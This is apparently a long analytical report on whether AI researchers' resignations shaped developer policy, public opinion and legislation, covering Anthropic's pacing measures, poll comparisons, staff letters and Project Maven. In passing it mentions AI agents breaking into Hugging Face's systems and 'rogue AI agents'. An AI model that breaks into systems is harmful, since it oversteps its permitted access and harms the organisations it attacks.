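1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
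2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The other two depend on people outside the company.

Amodei rejected the temporary ban. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A ban would freeze capabilities for a fixed period, regardless of what safety researchers achieved in that time. Under Amodei's plan, capabilities would keep improving, but only as fast as companies can make each model safe and outsiders can confirm it. He argues that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He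 considers today's models worth studying, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

When Amodei told CNN the next day that he mostly agreed with Coxon, he could therefore have been agreeing about the danger and the need to slow down, but not about the ban. He also did not resolve Coxon's objection to a private company deciding such things alone, because Anthropic would still choose its own speed for the time being. Paddo concluded on 13 September that the remark "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was reasonable a day after the essay, but Anthropic has since done several things that require it to give something up.

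On 18 September Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture is also an odd choice of evaluator, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

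Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a more convincing example. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR were working in the company's offices, and that Anthropic can still make them redact some sensitive findings. The redactions could be harmless or remove the most important part of a report. Readers can judge better once METR has published a report and said how much it had to leave out.

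At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

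Six weeks may matter much more for Anthropic's market position than for when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both measures. In the model, the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

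The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply to every major new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued the practice throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

These figures come from a speculative model built by people who want a pause, though Lifland credits Anthropic for the waiting period. They also measure only time, whereas the six-week delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which it could have done without slowing progress. Still, Amodei wrote in September that he wanted an extra year or two, and by December his company's own measures had gained weeks at best. He now recommends a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying.

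Amodei still opposes a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. The change is best described as procedural, since he did not reverse his position on a ban, the point Coxon cared about most.

It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. In the September essay, Amodei attributes his change of mind to the Hugging Face break-in and to AI having begun to speed up its own development that summer, not to a resignation. Paddo notes that the essay was part of a coordinated launch involving four chief executives in one news cycle, which would be difficult to arrange from scratch in four days. Staff had already asked for a way to slow down in July, and METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for some time. Anthropic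 and other companies also signed a White House accord that autumn, promising to work with outside evaluators.

Coxon may have hastened the essay's publication, sharpened its language or made the promises harder to abandon. An August draft without the commitment to evaluators would show that he did more than that, and one that already included the commitment would nearly rule it out, but Anthropic has published neither.

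His posts were also about OpenAI, which moved in the same direction but less decisively. Altman promised employee-like access on the same day Amodei did. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, and noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention it. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would narrow outsiders' access. So far this has happened only in part, since METR still has a role there but not the access Altman offered in September.

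### When leavers build a competitor

The group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 affected the industry more than anyone else in this history. They made no public demands of OpenAI. Their influence came through competition for staff, customers and attention, so OpenAI's response to their departure is a poor measure of it.

Amodei calls the intended effect a "race to the top". If one company shows that a safety practice is affordable, and attracts good people because of it, others will copy it. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

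There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and similar frameworks followed from OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Altman's promise on evaluators took less than a day. But Anthropic was not the only influence. METR, under an earlier name, had promoted such policies before any company had one, and the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its November 2023 summit. Copying can also be shallow, as OpenAI's agreements with its assessors suggest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a smaller worry about the recruiting method, that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised and so mislead the company they turn down.

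The opposing argument is that a new competitor makes every developer hurry. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic and rushed out ChatGPT that November to get ahead of it. If that is right, Anthropic's presence as a competitor helped to start the race, even though the company was being as cautious as its founders had intended.

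Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he still thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, and in October he defended it by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control.

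Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. Doing so does more harm than good if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as he believes they are. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks it would work less well.

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Schulman followed that August. Being able to move to a safety-minded competitor should make unhappy researchers' threats to leave more credible. It also makes it easier for them to give up on their old employer, which is how Hirschman expected an organisation to lose its best critics.

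Anthropic seems to have both spread safety policies and accelerated AI development to some degree. The spread of policies is easier to document because companies publish them with dates. The acceleration is harder to measure because, even without Anthropic, Google and Meta would have competed with OpenAI and ChatGPT's success would have drawn in investors. Whether the spread of safety practices was worth the acceleration depends on whether those practices will work on far more capable systems. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is a reason to doubt that they will.

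### The results

| Departure | What the leaver wanted | What followed | Grade | Already planned? | Other pressure | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Openness about who reviews papers | New rules on exits; promise to revise paper review | Procedure | No sign of it | Letter from over 2,600 staff | Partly |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Freedom to criticise | Release from most non-disparagement terms | Reversal | No sign of it | Leaked documents | Apparently |
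| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety put first | Team dissolved; board safety committee | Procedure | Partly | Senators; Seoul promises | Committee yes |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | No advertising without independent control of data | Test went ahead | No change found | – | A rival's commercials | – |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing specific | Promise to halt training weakened | No change found | Yes | Competition | – |
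| Kalinowski, OpenAI, 2026 | Firmer limits on military use | Contract amended before she left | No change found | – | Customers and staff | – |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Enforceable limits on military use | No amendment announced | No change found | – | Other staff | – |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Possibly a temporary ban on capability gains | Evaluators, six-week delay, 14-day wait | Procedure | Probably in part | Break-in; July letter; White House accord | Too early to say |

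The only reversal came from OpenAI, which dropped a contract term it could remove without slowing any product. When departing staff objected to the product, the customer or the speed of development, companies either created an oversight body or made no visible change. Similarly, officials who resigned from government rarely stopped a policy that could go ahead without them.

The table can't show how much the resignations mattered, because it includes only companies where someone resigned. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, the same day Leike criticised OpenAI. If OpenAI had published that document, most people would have credited Leike. But Google had no comparable resignation that spring, which suggests that developers were producing such policies anyway.

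A better test would compare changes at a company that had lost someone with changes over the same months at similar companies that had not. Even that would be difficult, because the developers watch and copy each other. A resignation at Anthropic can also change OpenAI's behaviour, so the two companies may look alike because the resignation affected both. Departures also tend to follow crises. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed Coxon and, by his own account, Amodei, so it could have led to both the resignation and the reforms without either influencing the other.

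## Do public resignations move opinion and legislation?

Laws can force an AI company to make changes it refused to make for a departing employee, but legislators rarely act on a complaint that few voters have heard. Coxon's warning reached far more people than the warning of anyone who resigned earlier, so it is the best case for testing whether a resignation can change public opinion or the law.

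### Why Coxon's warning spread

Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg, and Sharma's letter drew roughly one million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and Axios put the total above 110 million later that week. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, including repeat views, so the number of people who saw it was probably well below 100 million. Coxon's post still had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's.

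One likely reason is that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Axios wrote that the endorsement from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, made the warning "vastly more explosive". Readers could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but not Hubinger.

Recent incidents had also made the danger easier to picture. No AI agents had broken into another company's systems when Leike resigned, whereas Coxon posted two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

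Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to the data centres that AI companies need. Three organisations that track public opinion found that it turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction that summer. People who resent an industry over their power bills may be more willing to share bad news about it, even on other subjects.

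Coxon got publicity quickly by briefing the *Wall Street Journal* in advance. But Hinton was much more famous and gave an interview to the *New York Times*, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

Coxon's message was also more alarming than Leike's. Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years, a warning people could share without being interested in OpenAI's management.

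All of these conditions differed between 2024 and 2026, so the view counts can't show which mattered most. A better comparison would be with the audiences of Robinson, Kirsch and Liguori, who resigned a month after Coxon in much the same political climate. If their audiences were far smaller, the climate alone could not explain Coxon's reach, although readers may also have tired of such warnings by then.

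### Why repetition is not corroboration

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how a warning can gain credibility by spreading, a process they call an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind. A warning they see often seems more plausible, so more of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. As Lichtenberg points out, this can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one.

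In an information cascade, people have good reason to copy each other. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each of a thousand people has one private clue, which is right two times out of three. They announce their opinions in turn, after hearing all the earlier ones. If the first two people both call the claim true, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. A third person whose clue points the other way should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so all thousand people endorse the claim.

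The odds that the unanimous crowd is right are still only 4 to 1, because the last 998 opinions give no information about the clues behind them. If ten people had reached the same opinion without hearing each other, the odds would be more than 1,000 to 1.

Nobody knows how many of the people who shared Coxon's posts were copying others in this way, but very few could have had their own evidence about Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks could corroborate parts of his account from their own experience, but a senator alarmed by the posts adds no new evidence. The case for believing Coxon therefore depends on what he and a few colleagues knew, not on how many people read his posts.

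### What the polls can show

Pollsters can tell whether a warning changed public opinion only if they asked the same question before and after it. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare because most surveys cover only one point in time.

The polling company YouGov has some of the longest-running polls on AI risk. Since 2016 it has asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% named robots or AI that year. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden rise in that share after six years of tracking. Hinton's departure from Google that spring was at most one of several causes. ChatGPT had also just become popular, and senior AI researchers had signed a public statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

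On a second British survey question, the share of people who thought first of risks to human survival when they thought about AI hardly changed in 2023, despite the same news coverage. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* put that share at 18%. Heavy coverage had apparently made people rank AI higher among possible causes of extinction without making extinction the main thing they associated with AI.

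On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's posts, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. A single poll can't show a change in opinion, and worry was already high. In December 2025, YouGov had found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, though that question was worded differently.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned. The first two readings come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and a repeat that November, the next two from YouGov (2025), and the last from YouGov (2026).

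| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern was almost exactly the same at the last reading as at the first, although Hinton, Kokotajlo, Leike, Brundage, Campbell, Sharma and Hitzig all left in between. There is no sign that three years of resignations had a lasting cumulative effect on this concern, though any one of them might have raised it briefly or kept it from falling further. The largest rise, in spring 2025, did not follow any of the prominent departures.

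The series is less helpful for judging the effect of Coxon's resignation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The rise among liberals is large, but it covers three years and could have happened before Coxon resigned. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the national figure, and two polls of a thousand people can differ by that much by chance.

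The best comparison of opinion before and after the resignation comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question in March and September 2026. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That figure would probably have risen if Coxon's warning had turned people against AI in general. But someone can find AI useful every day and still fear that it will eventually be catastrophic, so the result doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction.

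### Five polls that do not make a trend

Headline figures from unrelated polls can easily look like a trend. Yahoo/YouGov reported 53% in October 2025, Politico about two-thirds in mid-September 2026, and Quinnipiac 73% at the end of that month. In date order, these figures seem to show that fear grew by 20 points in a year and rose sharply after Coxon's posts. The table adds two other polls from the same period.

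| Poll | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Think extinction from AI is likely | About a quarter |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
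| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

It is much more likely that the five results differ because people were answering different questions than because fear halved by early summer and then almost tripled. A person who puts the risk at 5% might call it moderate and be very concerned about it, but would not call it likely. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to accept than a claim that it will end the human race. People who say they are "concerned" may expect a disaster or may only think that one would be terrible.

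Even an answer of "likely" is a loose measure of what people believe. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, which Android Central (2025) covered, 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 14% must have said this and also said that AI would probably destroy humanity. Some of those answers were probably quick guesses, although the two beliefs don't strictly conflict, because people could destroy themselves with weaker AI.

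Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans said AI was "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Some people who would choose a pause over continuing presumably prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers it, so the 18-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that support for a halt fell in the two weeks between the polls.

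In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings that the technology could kill everyone, and 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. This suggests that a minority viewed such warnings in general with the suspicion directed at Anthropic, which was accused of using fear to promote its share sale.

### From "scary as hell" to a bill

Politicians responded to Coxon within days. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was promoting a ban on superintelligence and convening a briefing for senators the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

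The most concrete proposal was a bill from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported on 12 September that the bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that created a catastrophic risk, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The article credits Coxon with bringing the three senators together and says Congress had ignored earlier leavers.

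Both claims are overstated. Thune and Klobuchar had already sponsored an AI accountability bill together in November 2023. A national testing regime is also hard to write in four days, so much of the work had probably begun before Coxon posted. Former staff had addressed Congress before. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, but no federal law followed.

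Cruz's involvement is the most surprising part because he had tried to stop states from regulating AI, an idea the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. His support for federal testing could mean that Coxon or the summer's incidents had alarmed him. He could also still be pursuing his earlier goal, if a national law replaced the states' rules.

Sanders's campaign began before the resignation. He called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and Lichtenberg writes that he was already working on legislation to pause AI. Federal safety testing wasn't a new idea either. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory evaluation of advanced models in September 2025.

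By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Cruz bill had received a hearing or a vote, or that Congress had passed any law in response to Coxon. Three months is a short time, and members spent much of it campaigning for the November elections. But any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Donald Trump has also dismissed warnings about extinction, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

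Employees who left earlier may have had slightly more influence on state law. Several former OpenAI employees publicly supported a California safety bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A year later he signed a weaker bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects staff who report catastrophic risks. These provisions matched some of what the former employees wanted, but the bill's sponsor had been working on the issue before most of them spoke out, and Newsom had commissioned an expert report on it after his veto.

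### Separating Coxon from everything else

Americans were growing warier of AI before September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows, using a repeated question, that concern about AI in daily life rose over several years up to June. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. A poll taken after Coxon's posts should therefore show more worry than one from 2025, even if his resignation from Anthropic had no effect on opinion.

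The break-in and the July staff letter also came before his posts, and more warnings followed. The day after the resignation, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and wrote that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it. Three days later, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Musk and Altman endorsed his call (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Politico's pollsters began work the next day. Their respondents could have been reacting to any of these events, and Quinnipiac introduced its own results by referring to rogue AI agents, not to a resignation.

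If Coxon hastened Amodei's essay, he deserves some credit for its effect on the public, but a poll can't show whether he did.

A survey that was already under way on 8 September could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered in the days just before the posts with similar people who answered in the day or two after, before opinion had much time to change for other reasons. They would then need to ask again months later, because the effect of a frightening news story can wear off.

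Coxon's resignation appears to have caused most of the burst of attention that September. Hubinger spoke out in reply to Coxon, and their exchange prompted politicians to comment when they did. The resignation may also have made it easier for Cruz to support a safety bill in public. There is no good evidence that it changed how many Americans fear extinction, and it had not led to a law.

Fear alone may not put much pressure on Congress. In the poll for the magazine The Argument, taken a few months before Coxon left, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. To judge whether legislators have reason to act, repeating that question would be more useful than another poll on whether AI might kill everyone.

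## Can staff achieve more by staying?

In September 2026 Coxon, Hubinger and Marks gave similar accounts of the danger from AI, but only Coxon had left Anthropic. His warning spread partly because the other two backed it while they still worked there.

### Reasons to stay

Marks wrote, in the same thread in which he supported Coxon, that he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research there will make an extinction-level outcome less likely. He added that, insofar as developers have a plan for alignment, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Anyone who wants to help with that plan, or to find out early if it is failing, needs access to the newest models, which few outsiders have.

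Staff also influence many small decisions, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, or whether an odd result justifies another week of testing. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in protest but told Goldman he had probably made a positive difference there. He also said some members of Leike's former team had stayed and moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

People who stay often argue that someone less worried would replace them if they left. If so, the benefit of staying depends on how differently the replacement would do the job, which varies by role. A worried safety researcher may run a test that a less worried one would skip. A worried pretraining researcher would probably produce much the same model as an unworried one, so Coxon had less reason to stay, on this argument, than Marks does.

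AI companies make the same argument about themselves, but they point to less careful competitors rather than less careful successors. Kokotajlo distrusts this reasoning. He told Goldman that the majority view and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so it is no surprise when each company concludes that humanity would benefit if it won the race. That conclusion can still be true, but employees with a financial stake in it have good reason to check it with people who own no shares.

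### Reasons to leave

Some people leave because they don't want to be complicit, even if a replacement would do the same work. Nolan reported that Coxon asked other researchers whether they would keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder. Evidence that staff have influence doesn't fully answer the worry about complicity, because a person can do some good inside a project and still think it wrong to take part.

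Staying can also wear down a person's willingness to object. Like the Vietnam-era officials Thomson described, researchers may keep saving their influence for a more important dispute. Kokotajlo said that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He had begun to think about leaving before the November 2023 board crisis and regrets waiting until the following April. Employees who worry about staying too long could write down in advance which decision would make them leave, and check from time to time whether they have changed any of the company's decisions recently.

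Hinton left Google to speak freely, but Marks warned of human extinction while working at Anthropic. How much freedom people gain by leaving therefore depends on the employer, and OpenAI staff probably had more to gain after the dismissals of October 2026. Confidentiality agreements still bind people who leave.

Staff who leave may do better work elsewhere. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group, and Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic. Stanciuc reported that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he gave up this advantage, at least for now.

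### What departures do to those who remain

Safety staff who leave may also prompt colleagues to go. In *Turnover Contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) tested whether quitting spreads at a bank in the Midwest and an American company that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts. They surveyed 234 people in 45 branches of the bank and recorded who quit over the next two years. At the leisure company, they surveyed 8,663 people in 1,037 departments and recorded who quit over the next 18 months.

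The survey measured "job embeddedness", which is how strongly a person's skills, relationships, home life and potential losses from leaving tie them to their job. People were less likely to quit if their colleagues were more embedded, even after controlling for their own embeddedness and job satisfaction. When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between departments, the yearly chance of quitting was 8.5% instead of 15.4% at the leisure company and 4.2% instead of 12.9% at the bank.

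Felps and colleagues also asked employees at the bank whether they had revised their CVs, gone to interviews or looked for work in other ways. Employees whose colleagues did less job hunting, by one standard deviation, were 35% less likely to quit. This fits the idea that people consider leaving more seriously when they see others preparing to leave.

These are large effects, but Felps and colleagues acknowledge that their test was indirect. They did not observe what people saw or heard their colleagues do, and they measured colleagues' readiness to leave, not the effect of an actual resignation. A bad manager could make a whole branch want to leave without anyone copying anyone else. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, cites abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover. Still, bank and golf club employees rarely leave over a principle, so the effect may be much larger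 or smaller among AI researchers.

Departures from OpenAI in 2024 are consistent with contagion. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety left within several months. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its new employees for two years, while Anthropic kept 80% and Google DeepMind 78%. SignalFire's figures cover all kinds of staff, and Kokotajlo's is one former employee's estimate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AGI safety staff were leaving OpenAI much faster than their colleagues. They may have influenced each other, or they may all have reacted to the same events, such as the end of Leike's team.

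Some of the people who left OpenAI went to work for its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of people who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development. It lists two of the eight leavers whom Goldman named in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, as Anthropic employees, and Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer. Departures like these weaken safety work at one company without necessarily weakening it across the industry.

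### Google and Project Maven

Staff who stay can also act together. In 2018 Google employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Fortune (2018), they wanted him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed by April. In May about a dozen employees were resigning, some for ethical reasons and others because they thought managers weren't being open or listening to staff.

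On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. By then more than 4,000 people had signed the petition, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) also puts the number at about 4,000, but the Express Tribune's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* gives a figure of more than 6,400. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so by the lower count the petitioners succeeded with about 5% of the staff.

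It helped that the protesting staff asked for something Google could easily do, because the contract was small and the company only had to let it expire in March 2019. Google did give up some future business, since managers had described Maven to staff as a way to win more lucrative government work. In October 2018 it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

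Under pressure from its staff, Google included a promise not to develop AI for weapons in the principles it published in June 2018. It dropped that promise on 4 February 2025 (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). By then the pressure had weakened, and nothing forced Google to keep its promise. After Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that its employees' leverage now appeared limited. Google had fired dozens of people in 2024 over sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, which gave the remaining staff a reason to be cautious. Several rival developers had also begun to accept military work, so objectors had fewer places to go.

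### The threat to leave OpenAI

The most powerful staff action at an AI developer was a campaign to reinstate Altman at OpenAI, rather than a safety protest. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine, but few doubted that the great majority were. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

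Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Two of the three directors left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Investors had also pressed for Altman's return, so the staff did not achieve this alone, but the board could hardly have run a company that had lost 97% of its employees.

The threat to resign was probably weaker than it looked. According to Personnel Today, the letter said only that the signatories "may choose to resign". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that staff used the letter as a bargaining chip and had little wish to work for Microsoft. Wccftech adds that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at the same pay was only verbal, and that some people felt pressured to sign. But the directors would have taken an enormous risk by assuming that the staff were bluffing.

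Money also helped unite the staff. OpenAI had recently been valued at $86 billion, and employees were about to sell some of their shares. The sale would have fallen through if the company had collapsed, so employees stood to gain from their own demand. Staff who ask a company to slow down for safety, by contrast, may be asking their colleagues to accept a lower share price.

Even senior figures who signed the letter did not necessarily support Altman. Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had backed his removal. He then signed the letter, and testified in May 2026 that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

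The outcome was a defeat for people worried about AGI. According to Goldman, three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Kokotajlo said this "sort of sealed the deal" for him.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that Marks and Coxon both signed. The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not threaten to leave.

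Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing the letter. akrolsmir counted 1,134 on the first day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found 1,324 by 2 August. Lichtenberg's "more than 1,100" is an early count of the same letter, and Nolan's "more than 1,300" is a later one. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 did not give their names publicly.

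About half of those early signatories worked at Anthropic. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from that evening that compared the signatures with employee numbers from LinkedIn. It suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages don't reflect seniority, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

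OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, so signing it was hardly a revolt against employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies could easily endorse the letter because the signatories wanted the government to act, and no company had to give up a model or a contract.

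Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He thought phrases such as "emerging risks" hid how many experts fear the end of civilisation. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. They disagree about what such a letter is for. Vague wording helps show politicians how widespread a concern is but gives staff little to hold their employers to.

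Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter. But according to thezvi, Altman had already described a partial halt at OpenAI in a podcast by the day after publication. The Hugging Face break-in therefore explains OpenAI's decision better, although managers may have known that the letter was coming. The letter did win some political support from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, who endorsed it on 4 August and called for mandatory rules.

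Signing did not satisfy everyone for long. Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Liguori and Kirsch, who left Google DeepMind in October, had also signed.

### Why a threat can work better than a resignation

| Action | Who took part | Unity | Could the employer manage without them? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed; about a dozen resigned | Staff argued openly | Mostly, though AI specialists were scarce | End one contract; ban warfare technology | Contract ended; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
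| OpenAI, 2023 | 747 of 770 threatened to leave | Almost total, with some pressure to sign | No | Reinstate Altman; replace the board | Altman returned; two of three directors left |
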